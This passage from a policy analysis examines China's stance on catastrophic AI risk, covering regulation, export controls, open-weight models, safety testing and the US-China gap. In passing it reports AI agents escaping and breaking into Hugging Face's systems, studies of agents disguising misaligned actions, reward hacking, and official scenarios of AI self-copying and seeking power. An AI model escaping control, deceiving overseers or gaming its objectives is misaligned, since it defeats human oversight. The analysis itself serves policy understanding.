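Despite this diplomacy, China has not publicly offered to limit its own AI development. It has not invited foreign inspectors into its data centers or named a level of capability at which its companies should stop. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, comes closest to setting a threshold. It calls for testing and assessment based on levels of risk, but does not define the levels or their consequences.

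The United States has not offered these things either, and Trump told the UN in September 2026 that he would reject any global mechanism to control AI. But the argument for Chinese caution depends on China being willing to give something up. Evidence of that willingness is still missing, and the American refusal does not provide it.

The principle of human control is also vaguer than the no-first-use pledge. In 1964 China promised that it would never use nuclear weapons first. When Xi says that AI must stay under human control, he states a rule for everybody without saying what China will do to follow it. A comparable promise would be that no Chinese company will ever run a model it cannot reliably shut down. Outsiders would struggle to verify that too, but an accident could at least show that China had broken it.

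### Misuse or loss of control

Chinese leaders have spoken most clearly about misuse. They can easily agree with the United States that terrorists should not get help with biological weapons, because a biological attack could hurt either country and preventing one threatens neither government's plans. But the phrase "misuse and abuse" is broad, and Chinese officials could apply it to fraud, political speech the Party dislikes, or American military AI.

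"Human control" is harder to interpret. It can mean that a soldier rather than a machine decides to fire, which was the subject in Lima, or that people keep control of the technology itself. In a one-party state, it can also mean that the authorities control what AI systems tell the public. In technology policy, Chinese officials have for years used the phrase "secure and controllable" for equipment that does not leave China dependent on foreign suppliers.

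Some statements are more specifically about keeping AI under human control. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that AI must not become a runaway horse and that people must be able to stop it at critical moments. At the World Economic Forum in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car, saying that nobody can accelerate with confidence if the brakes do not work. Ding's comparison also reflects a common attitude in Chinese policy, that the purpose of safety measures is to make fast development possible.

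That attitude may be sensible for most AI, but it is less suitable for a superintelligence if the developers cannot test their means of stopping it until it is already running. Chinese leaders have not said publicly what they would do if their scientists reported that a model was very valuable but that they could not be sure of stopping it.

### Worry or advantage

The case for sincerity is that Chinese leaders have been consistent, including at home. The 2023 initiative included the language about human control, and Xi was still using it in Shenzhen three years later, after a change of American administration and a large improvement in Chinese models. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi told senior officials that AI brought unprecedented risks and asked for early warning and emergency response.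 Instructions to officials are better evidence of sincerity than speeches to foreigners because the officials may act on them, but the Party chose to publish these, which makes them weaker evidence than secret documents would be.

China's leaders also have a selfish reason to worry, since an AI system that nobody could control might end their own rule.

On a cynical reading, China loses little by recommending caution because it trails the United States, and rules that bind everyone will hold back the leader first. Its calls for openness help it oppose American export controls, and its offers of technology and training win it friends in poorer countries. The Geneva talks fit this reading well, since China used a meeting about AI risk to complain about restrictions.

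The suggestion that China's warnings about AI are chiefly a way of winning over the Global South is less convincing than it looks. Poorer countries mostly want access to AI, and China appeals to them by offering it rather than by warning them of its dangers. In Shenzhen, Xi talked to the region about growth and raised safety mainly with Trump. If winning over poorer countries were the warnings' main purpose, one would expect him to stress them more to that audience. They may still help China look responsible beside an American president who calls the danger a hoax.

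Asia Times reports the same suspicion in China, where state media and commentators thought the Trump administration had asked for AI talks because it feared losing the race. Each side can dismiss the other's concern as the tactic of a country that is falling behind, whether or not that concern is real.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete. That seems right for China. Its leaders are probably worried about AI and also glad to use that worry against American policy, and these motives have not yet conflicted. Their statements are decent evidence that they are concerned, but almost no evidence that they are cautious.

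### An offer that would be hard to fake

The two readings predict different behavior only where safety would cost China something. Some possible offers would therefore be much more informative than others.

| Offer from China | Cost to China | Value as evidence of caution |
|---|---|---|
| Another call for human control | None | Very low |
| A worldwide freeze at China's current level of capability | Small, since the United States would give up more | Low |
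| Prompt reports of accidents at its own AI companies | Embarrassment and some secrets | Moderate |
| Outside safety tests before a company publishes a powerful model's weights | Slower releases and less influence abroad | High |
| A limit on training, with inspectors in both countries' data centers | Secrets, and perhaps the chance to catch up | Very high, if the United States might accept |

The freeze, like China's offers of a mutual no-first-use treaty, would mainly require a sacrifice from the United States. Such proposals for equal restraint therefore reveal little about China's government, even though the freeze would look like the boldest proposal other than inspections.

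Even an offer of inspections would carry little risk for Beijing if it knew that Trump would turn it down. His hostility to global rules lets China propose almost anything without having to carry it out. To test whether Xi was serious, an American government could propose a small, verifiable step that applied equally to both countries. Acceptance would be hard to explain as propaganda, but a refusal would not settle the matter, because China might fear spying more than AI.

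China can also act without waiting for the United States. If Moonshot or another company had a serious accident, the government could use the incident line to report it before foreign journalists found out. It could also require outside tests before companies publish the weights of models that might help someone build a biological weapon, and keep that requirement even while American export controls remained.

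The no-first-use pledge shows that a promise made by the weaker side can last. China kept repeating it after becoming much stronger, perhaps because leaders had tied the country's reputation to it. But the pledge was specific from the start, and for decades China kept its warheads off its missiles, which left it somewhat less secure. A promise about AI would deserve similar confidence only if it were as specific and China gave something up to keep it.

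## What China's rules and AI developers do about dangerous models

China's diplomats have offered little that would burden Chinese AI companies, but its regulators routinely restrict what those companies can do. They decide which chatbots may be released to the public, and since October 2026 they have required companies to register before sending some kinds of AI technology abroad. If Chinese leaders are cautious about catastrophic AI risk, their domestic rules ought to reflect it.

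The measures differ a great deal in legal force:

| Measure | Binding? | What it does about catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | Yes | Require testing before public release, mostly of content |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024, revised in 2025 and 2026 | No | Describes loss of control and recommends precautions |
| Industry safety commitments, 2024 | No | Promise safety teams and testing |
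| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Official guidance, weaker than law | Ask developers to be able to stop a misbehaving agent |
| Rules on AI companions, July 2026 | Yes | Nothing directly |
| Registration before export, October 2026 | Yes | Tells the government who is getting the technology |
| Revised list of banned and restricted exports, October 2026 | Published as a draft | Would ban some dangerous exports and require licenses for others |

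### Registration before public release

The Interim Measures cover generative AI services that could influence public opinion, which in practice means almost any general-purpose chatbot. Before offering such a service to the public in mainland China, a company must assess the service's security and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. AI companies must also obey broader laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, which Duan (2026), in *China AI Note*, lists as in force.

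The technical standard for these assessments, first issued in 2024, lists 31 risks, most of which concern what a chatbot might say. Much of the testing serves the older purpose of political censorship, and the rest deals with matters such as discrimination, trade secrets and privacy. None of the 31 risks is about whether a model could escape its operators' control or help someone make a pathogen.

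A model can pass if at least 90 percent of a sample of its answers are acceptable. That standard is reasonable for rude or biased answers but far too lax for instructions on making nerve gas, so it was evidently not designed for that kind of harm.

The Interim Measures also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public, so a laboratory can train a powerful system and use it to write code or run experiments without registering anything. The risk of losing control of a system may be greatest in this period before public release.

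Registration could still become useful, because Chinese companies are used to clearing launches with the regulator and officials could add tests for dangerous capabilities to the same procedure. So far, officials have shown more urgency about other harms. In April 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued binding rules on AI companions. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes the rules as softer overall than the draft but stricter on protecting children.

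Fear of lawsuits might also make companies careful. China's Supreme People's Court has set out how judges should handle harm caused by generative AI, according to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. A software provider is liable for harm only if it was at fault. Under the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care relative to users as a system becomes more autonomous, and the standard is harsher for robots. This gives companies some reason to test their agents, but a lawsuit comes after the harm, and no company could pay the damages for a catastrophe.

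### Loss of control in official documents

Chinese regulators have written directly about the risk of losing control of AI. In September 2024, a national standards committee working under the CAC published the AI Safety Governance Framework. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the framework's drafters could not rule out that future AI would acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

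The September 2025 version went further, describing a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence that would come before the AI acquired resources and copied itself. It also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert commentary on the CAC's website, the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development.

However, the framework is not legally binding, and it sets no level of capability at which a developer must stop.

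The framework's recommendations could later become requirements, because the committee that publishes it also writes the standards that regulators use in their assessments. Wagner and Lindblad's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered a third version of the framework in September 2026, shortly before Xi met Trump in Washington. It also reported that month that the regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks. Officials have been paying attention to these risks for two years, but the registration tests still mostly concern content.

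The rules for AI agents are more practical. An agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, for example by running programs or using a company's accounts. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies told developers to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents. Their guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with poisoned training data and tampering with algorithms. Under the guidelines, users should also keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

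An agent that deletes the wrong files is a much smaller problem than one that resists shutdown, but developers need some of the same tools for both, including ways to monitor the system and stop it. The principle that users have the final say is harder to apply, because an agent may take thousands of small steps in an hour, and a person who approves them all without reading them has only nominal control. The guidelines also deal with agents that people use, but an agent working inside the lab that built it may have no outside user to object.

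According to AI Safety in China, a wave of Chinese studies describes agents that put finishing a task ahead of safety or disguise misaligned actions as legitimate behavior. Official standards let developers commission safety assessments from outside bodies, but The Straits Times notes that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies. This option is a weak safeguard, because the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to hire an outside assessor.

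A national AI law could make some of this compulsory. Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research into broader legislation. At least three groups of Chinese legal scholars have written drafts. The one from Nanjing University is a short list of principles that leaves the details to later regulations, so a law like it might change little for years.

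The essay *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* suggests a more demanding test, arguing that China's appeals for cooperation would become more credible if it passed a binding law at least as strong as California's SB 53. That law requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The test is fair, partly because SB 53 doesn't limit what a company may train and China could copy it without waiting for an agreement with the United States.

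### The October 2026 export measure

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a license. Of China's measures, this proposal comes closest to controlling frontier models themselves. The ministries asked for public comments by November 15.

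The Ministry of Commerce issued this draft list with a registration requirement that took effect the same day (商务部, 2026). Until the final list comes into force, anyone exporting a technology on the draft must register first. The requirement applies to selling the technology, licensing it for use abroad, or letting a foreign party take control of its Chinese owner. It also covers exports that were already under way. On the form, exporters mainly give the technology's sender, recipient, destination and intended use, and the value of the deal.

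The information the ministry lists does not include test results, so a company could apparently complete the form without checking whether its model can help with a cyberattack.

#### What the draft would restrict

According to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), the draft targets data, sensitive uses and computing power. It would ban exports of large models trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the ban would also cover agents that serve critical infrastructure, national defense or core government affairs.

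Press reports give two thresholds for restricting the weights of frontier models: more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, or more than 2 trillion parameters. Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and its weights are the file that holds them. A common approximation relates the two thresholds:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per word fragment × word fragments in the training data

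A model that used all 2 trillion of its parameters for each word fragment would reach 10^26 operations after training on about 8.3 trillion fragments. But many large Chinese models use only a small share of their parameters for each fragment. A model with 3 trillion parameters that used 50 billion at a time and was trained on 30 trillion fragments would take about 9 × 10^24 operations to train. It would be well over the second threshold despite using less than a tenth of the operations set by the first.

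The parameter threshold may therefore catch more Chinese models than the computing threshold. TMTPost (钛媒体) reports in *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 has 3.5 trillion, although the article has errors elsewhere. Both thresholds are crude measures of danger. A company could avoid the parameter threshold by stopping at 1.9 trillion, and a smaller model trained on certain biology data might be more dangerous than a huge one used to write advertisements.

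#### The case that it is a safety measure

The commerce ministry presents the measure partly as protection against catastrophe. In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (央视新闻, 2026), published by the state broadcaster CCTV, the ministry's spokesperson said that attackers could use AI that writes and mutates malicious code against critical infrastructure, and that terrorists or other non-state groups might get hold of such AI. The ministry therefore wants to ban exports of this technology, restrict AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, and make sure AI stays under human control. The same notice would ban exports of some technology for working with pathogens.

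The treatment of online access is consistent with a concern for safety. The controls do not cover a foreign customer who uses a restricted model through the developer's own servers, but they generally cover one who receives a copy to run locally. The developer can watch for abuse on its servers and cut off a customer, but it cannot do either once the customer has a copy.

#### The case that it is strategic

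Much of the rest looks like ordinary technology competition. The same announcement covers 12 solar technologies, from making polysilicon to making cells. The ministry mentions their uses in space and defense, but they pose no risk of escaping human control. Its spokesperson also promised to remove technologies from the list once they were no longer advanced. That promise fits a government protecting an industrial lead better than one worried about misuse, because an old tool for making malware can still do damage.

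The history of the measure supports the same conclusion. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that in July 2026 the ministry consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting transfers of training data and foreign downloads of their models' weights, while still letting foreigners use the models online. The United States had imposed its own controls shortly before. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the American step as novel because officials treated even giving someone access to a model as an export. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) described the Chinese draft as part of the rivalry between the two countries.

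The ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not directed at any country, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). But the ministry also promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July. A country's membership is weak evidence of whether its criminals or terrorists would misuse a model.

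#### The exemption for open release

The draft's treatment of open-weight models is the largest problem for reading the draft as a safety measure. Companies that publish restricted AI technology openly would qualify for automatic licenses, which the ministry says they would get almost as soon as they applied. Once the technology was public, the controls would no longer apply to it.

This is backward from a safety standpoint. A developer could need a full license to send a restricted model to one hospital in Brazil, but only an automatic one to give it to everyone in the world. The exemption makes more sense if the ministry's main aim is to keep control of data and sensitive know-how without losing foreign users.

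On October 22, six days after the announcement, a social media account affiliated with CCTV reported the first completed registrations, by DeepSeek and MiniMax. Cailian Press (财联社), in *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026), reports that MiniMax's registration covered some recently released models and some not yet released, for both open publication and licensing abroad. Officials probably could not have tested the unreleased models thoroughly in six days, though they may have known about them earlier.

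The government may have wanted more than registration. The official text requires companies only to register, but the account wrote that the two companies had "obtained" the rights to release and license their models, and AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) called this state approval. If registration works as permission, officials can withhold it. Catherine Thorbecke similarly argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is not stopping the release of models but is making clear that it can.

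The measure is therefore both strategic and protective, but mainly strategic. It gives officials advance notice of what is leaving the country and a legal way to stop it, which they would need if they ever became cautious about the spread of AI. If officials delayed a popular open model because it was good at designing toxins, that would be much better evidence of caution than anything in the October text.

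### What developers test and publish

In December 2024 seventeen Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, also signed safety commitments drawn up by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses before release, and be more open about what their systems can do. The commitments include no penalties for companies that break them.

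They are also weaker than the international commitments that Zhipu, now also called Z.ai, had signed in Seoul that May. Companies that signed promised to define which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. This is a promise of restraint in acquisition, the kind of restraint most relevant to loss of control. Zhipu missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing its thresholds.

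Leading Chinese companies seldom publish the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against extreme AI risks, compared seven developers in its AI Safety Index. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported substantial tests of whether their models could help with large-scale harm such as biological or cyber terrorism. DeepSeek and Zhipu had not, nor had the American companies Meta and xAI. Two months later DeepSeek published safety test results for its R1 model in Nature, but the tests mostly measured how often the model gave harmful answers and how easily users could trick it into giving them.

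The index gave DeepSeek and Zhipu an F overall in July 2025. In the December edition, they and Alibaba each received a D or D-minus, while the highest-scoring companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, got only a C-plus. No company from either country scored above a D on planning for existential risks.

The grades depend heavily on what companies publish. The institute cautioned that self-regulation and disclosure are less customary in China, where companies rely more on government rules. A Chinese laboratory might test a model for biological risks and tell only the regulator, in which case outsiders could not give it credit. But the known registration tests do not cover those risks. The scores also predate the much more capable models of 2026.

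*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* claims that all of China's frontier companies have worse safety and transparency practices than even xAI. The index only partly supports this, since xAI was also in the D range in December, barely ahead of Zhipu. The best American companies are far ahead of the leading Chinese ones, but the worst American companies are not much better than the Chinese.

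Some of the most serious testing in China happens outside the companies with the most popular models. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, published a framework with "red lines" for risks such as biological weapons and self-replication. The laboratory then tested models from several developers and found that none had crossed a red line. Concordia also runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitor, which scores models from China and elsewhere on what they can do and how well their safeguards work. Wagner and Lindblad's newsletter reported in August 2026 that the monitor's risk indices had risen severalfold. The increase means that safeguards had not kept up, but it does not show that developers became more careless, because an index can rise when models become more capable, when safeguards weaken, or both.

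The companies also appear to be doing more safety work themselves. The same newsletter reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had created a safety department, and it described how DeepSeek tries to prevent reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing its task. A company has commercial reasons to fix that, because customers don't want an agent that fakes its results. The research may also help with loss of control, but it doesn't show that the company would accept a delay for safety.

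### Open-weight models

Chinese developers' boldest practice is publishing the weights of some of their best models. Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026) cites an official of China's industry ministry for the worldwide total. Many of these downloads must be automated or repeated, so the figure doesn't show the number of users, but no one can now control the copies.

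#### The case for publishing

Open weights let people run a model on their own computers, adapt it and avoid depending on a foreign company. Poorer countries and small firms benefit most. Outsiders can also study a model closely and find faults its developer missed or kept quiet about.

Security teams want open models partly because a model that refuses to discuss malicious code can obstruct people defending against it. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyze a break-in to its systems by OpenAI agents that had escaped. More tightly restricted American models had proved less useful, The Straits Times reports.

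Supporters can add that a release should be judged by the extra danger it creates, which is small if an attacker can already download a similar model.

#### The case against

The argument that a new open model adds little danger when people can already download similar ones fails for the first model that can do something seriously dangerous. Its developers may not know that it is the first. If they discover after releasing it that it can guide an amateur through making a virus, they cannot withdraw it. Users can train away its safeguards, and nobody can monitor what they ask it.

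Open release helps defenders most when they can fix the weakness an attacker would exploit. A software company can use a model to find a hole in its code and close it within days, but a vaccine against a new virus takes months or longer to make and distribute. A policy of open release that works for cybersecurity could therefore be disastrous for biosecurity.

A developer can reduce the risk without keeping its weights secret forever. It can give outside testers early access, or offer a model online for some months and publish the weights only if no serious problem appears. Wagner and Lindblad's newsletter reported in September 2026 that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages. One staged release does not establish a policy, but it is the sort of step a cautious company would take, even if it lost some users by doing so.

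The government has not settled on a policy for open-weight models. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) warns against taking Xi's praise of open source as a sign that Beijing has accepted the risks. The Interim Measures call for equal emphasis on development and security, and Webster thinks officials know the two can conflict but insist on having both. Officials can manage this as long as open models are not dangerous enough to force a choice. Industry also has input, and Chinese developers used the summer's consultations to warn regulators about tighter controls, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

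#### The distillation dispute

American officials object to how some of these models were made as well as to their release. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. When American officials threatened investigations and sanctions over distillation, China's commerce ministry replied that the United States was stigmatizing Chinese companies on "fabricated grounds".

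The dispute is mostly about property and competition, but it also matters for safety. A company that distills a model can acquire some of its abilities without repeating its developer's tests, and may not copy its safeguards. The company also needs less computing power, so it can more easily stay under a threshold such as 10^26 operations.

### Deployment, spread and acquisition

Restraint is most visible in deployment. Chinese companies have to register a chatbot before they open it to the public, and the agent guidelines push them to include ways to stop a system. Regulators designed these controls mainly for harms other than catastrophic ones, and the controls apply only when a company is about to release a model to the public. Still, complying takes companies time and money, and officials could fairly easily extend the controls to cover dangerous capabilities.

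China has recently created the means to restrain the spread of AI but has barely used them. The state now learns about some exports beforehand, but it plans to let open releases through almost automatically. In the early years of China's nuclear exports, the government itself decided to help Pakistan, whereas private companies are spreading AI and officials have mostly encouraged them.

China shows very little restraint in acquiring powerful models. None of the measures described here requires a company to get permission before training a frontier model, pause when a model reaches a certain capability, or report what its most powerful unreleased system can do. The Straits Times reported that the Global Times dismissed Anthropic's September 2026 call for slower development as a "Cold War" tactic. The United States has not limited the training of frontier models either, so this does not make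 China unusually reckless. But China's government has far more power over its companies than Washington has, so if it were especially cautious about dangerous technology, it would have had good opportunities to show it here.

Chinese officials may be doing more in private. They often steer companies through meetings and phone calls that leave no public trace, and they could tell a laboratory to delay a training run in the same way. The lack of a published limit is therefore weaker evidence that no limit exists than it would be in a country where regulators have to act publicly. Still, the available evidence resembles China's nuclear pattern of acquiring a technology quickly and controlling its use afterward.

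## Whether restraint would survive a Chinese lead

China has trailed the United States in both nuclear weapons and AI. How much to fear a Chinese lead in AI depends on how China would behave if it were ahead, and its nuclear record contains no example of that.

### Predicting a leader from a follower

The American nuclear stockpile is about six times the size of China's, and the gap used to be far wider. Everything outsiders know about Chinese nuclear policy therefore comes from a period when China had at most about 17 percent as many warheads as the United States. That record does not show whether China would remain restrained if it were ahead.

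A government that wants only to be able to retaliate and one that hopes to dominate can behave the same way until their ability to retaliate is secure. Specialists still disagree about whether China has reached that point.

Followers also have easier decisions. The United States had tested an atomic bomb and a hydrogen bomb before China began work on its own. Chinese scientists knew that these weapons worked and that they did not destroy the world, which Arthur Compton had not known for certain in the 1940s. The leader in AI may have to decide whether to run a system unlike any before it, a kind of decision China has never faced with a nuclear weapon.

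Pessimists who predict that China will drop its caution once it is ahead are also extending a pattern far beyond the cases that support it.

### How far behind China is

American companies have built every model at the frontier since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its data run to December 2025 and show Chinese models trailing by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. In July CAISI (2026) judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from December 2025.

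The gap is smaller in hacking, where Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best American models by four to seven months. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025.

Others describe the race as nearly level. Caixin Global (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which puts the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3 percent. But the difference can be much larger on specific practical tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test with 41 known flaws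 in browser software, the American models ran code of their choice in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China warned in a joint report (2026) that the United States could no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. In their main example, a Z.ai model in September matched the hacking ability of an American model that, five months earlier, its developer had judged too dangerous to release. That gap is only slightly shorter than six months, so the example is alarming mainly because anyone can download the Chinese model.

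China may now fall further behind. On November 19, 2026, the United States began to require licenses for some uses of advanced American chips in overseas data centers, which Chinese companies had rented to get around import limits. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule restricts sales to outside data centers in countries under American arms embargoes and requires licenses for five more countries. Moonshot usually makes a major release every six months, but would expect one to take a year or longer if it lost all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai's next flagship model is already late, partly because American companies have become better at stopping others from distilling their models. Ahmed (2026),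 in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that the gap could be as long as nine months.

These forecasts rest partly on anonymous sources, and companies hurt by a rule have good reason to stress the damage. Scarcity has also pushed Chinese engineers to use resources more efficiently. Z.ai says its newest model, GLM-5.4, performs as well as models about three or four times its size.

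China is therefore not close to taking the lead, but it could do so if it learned to make enough advanced chips at home, if someone there found a method that needs far less computing power, or if the United States slowed down. Such a lead would probably be a matter of months at first.

### What China wants from AI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China is not racing to build AGI, although many Americans assume it is. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, and that its top leaders had not made it a national target. They found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. In their view, the government mainly wants AI to raise productivity and move the economy away from cheap exports.

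They cite two policies in particular. One is the AI+ Initiative, which promotes the use of AI throughout the economy. The State Council's 2025 plan for it aims for more than 70 percent adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, but sets no date for AGI. The other is the Party's 2024 resolution on reform, which sets goals for economic development and for overcoming technological bottlenecks. More recent evidence supports this view. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that Beijing encourages distillation as a way to get cheap AI into factories.

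People who think China wants AGI can also cite documents. In 2017 the State Council set the goal of making China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to take the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* seriously. The phrase is the usual Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean general-purpose AI such as a chatbot, so the instruction doesn't settle whether the Politburo wants AGI. Chinese companies have been more explicit. DeepSeek's founder has called AGI his company's goal, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive said that the ultimate goal was superintelligence.

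The documents favor Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's side of the argument about priorities, but they are weaker evidence of what China would do if AGI seemed within reach. A country short of chips has good reason to prefer wide use of adequate models, and DW reports that American restrictions did push Chinese companies toward "good enough" technology. China's plans may change if chips become plentiful. The lack of a visible crash program is only modestly reassuring, since China built its missile silos without announcing them.

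Whether restraint would survive also depends on the kind of lead China gains. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that America's strategy of focusing on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper open models. China could win most of the world's users and run the most automated factories while staying some months behind the frontier. That kind of lead would give it little reason to train a system its engineers could not control.

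### Why a lead might make China more careful

A country that is well ahead has less reason to fear being overtaken. In the deployment model discussed earlier, a large lead lowers r, the chance that a rival deploys first, so the government will accept less risk. If American companies were two years behind, Beijing could order a year of tests and still deploy first.

A three-month lead would not leave much time for testing, however, and countries that are ahead do not always want to use their lead for safety. The United States is ahead now. In May 2026 President Trump postponed an order that would have let companies submit advanced models for voluntary government review before release. He explained that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that" (quoted in Ferguson 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*).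 He signed a weaker version of the order in June. Trump has other reasons to dislike regulation, so this one example does not establish a rule, but it shows that a government can try to protect its lead rather than use the time for testing.

The Party's desire for control is a better reason to expect caution. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay, two days before trading was due to begin. The listing would have been the largest in history. China was a world leader in mobile payments, but the government was willing to damage its most successful company in the field because officials thought it had become too powerful and its lending too risky.

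Regulators could delay Ant without much harm to China's position abroad because no foreign company could take over Chinese payments in the meantime. Officials could also find the risks that worried them in the company's accounts. They might not notice a dangerous model inside a laboratory, and if Americans were close behind, China could lose its lead by stopping it.

If China led in AI, it might stop at a level it considered sufficient, as it did for decades with nuclear warheads. That is plausible if the government wants AI mainly for factories, hospitals and offices, but not if it wants the most powerful system possible. A shortage of chips now makes modest aims attractive. A lead would remove that shortage, so it is hard to tell from China's present restraint whether it would hold back then.

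### Why a lead might make China less careful

Pessimists can point to China's nuclear expansion, which came once the country had both money and a powerful rival. If fear of that rival drove the expansion, a Chinese lead in AI ought to reduce the fear. The expansion is a more worrying precedent if Zhao is right that Xi wanted American leaders to accept a new balance of power. A leader with that aim would see a large lead in AI as an even better way to achieve it.

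A second difficulty is that a lead has no agreed stopping point. A country that is catching up can stop at parity, and the American and Soviet governments built treaties around roughly equal numbers. But a country in front can always find a reason to widen its lead, especially when it can't tell how fast its rival is improving. Beijing could set itself a fixed margin, such as six months ahead of the best American model, but it would have to measure the gap accurately, and American companies keep some of their best work secret.

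The Party might also come to depend on its lead. If Chinese AI protected the country's networks, monitored unrest and gave the military an advantage over Taiwan, losing the lead would look like a threat to the Party's survival. Officials would then be reluctant to switch off a system for safety reasons. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller warns that fear of a rival's breakthrough could provoke an attack even if the breakthrough was not real. If China led, it would have to worry about being attacked, which would encourage it to hide its projects and finish them quickly.

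China's nuclear weapons would ease some of this fear. James Fearon argues in the same collection that even a state with huge advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. But the weapons would not protect the Party from unrest at home, which it tends to worry about at least as much as invasion.

### Where China already leads

China is behind in nuclear warheads but well ahead in land-based regional missiles. In a 1987 treaty that did not include China, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By 2020 the Pentagon counted more than 1,250 Chinese missiles in this range, while the United States had none. The Trump administration left the treaty in 2019 and wanted a new one that included China. Fu Cong of China's Foreign Ministry refused and warned China's neighbors not to accept American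 missiles, while China kept building its own.

China's missile buildup is evidence against the idea that, when ahead, it stops building weapons once it has enough. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the missiles make up for American superiority in aircraft carriers, submarines and bombers. China led in one kind of weapon but was still the weaker power overall, and it probably did not think of itself as ahead. The missiles also pose little danger to China itself, so the case has no bearing on whether it would run an AI system that might escape its control.

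Rare earths are a clearer advantage. These metals go into magnets for cars, missiles and many other products, and China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licenses for seven of the metals. Several foreign carmakers had to stop production lines because they could not get magnets. In October, after the United States extended its technology restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, China added five more metals and claimed authority over some goods made abroad with Chinese material. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of that month, China suspended the October measures for a year in return for American concessions, but it kept the April license requirements.

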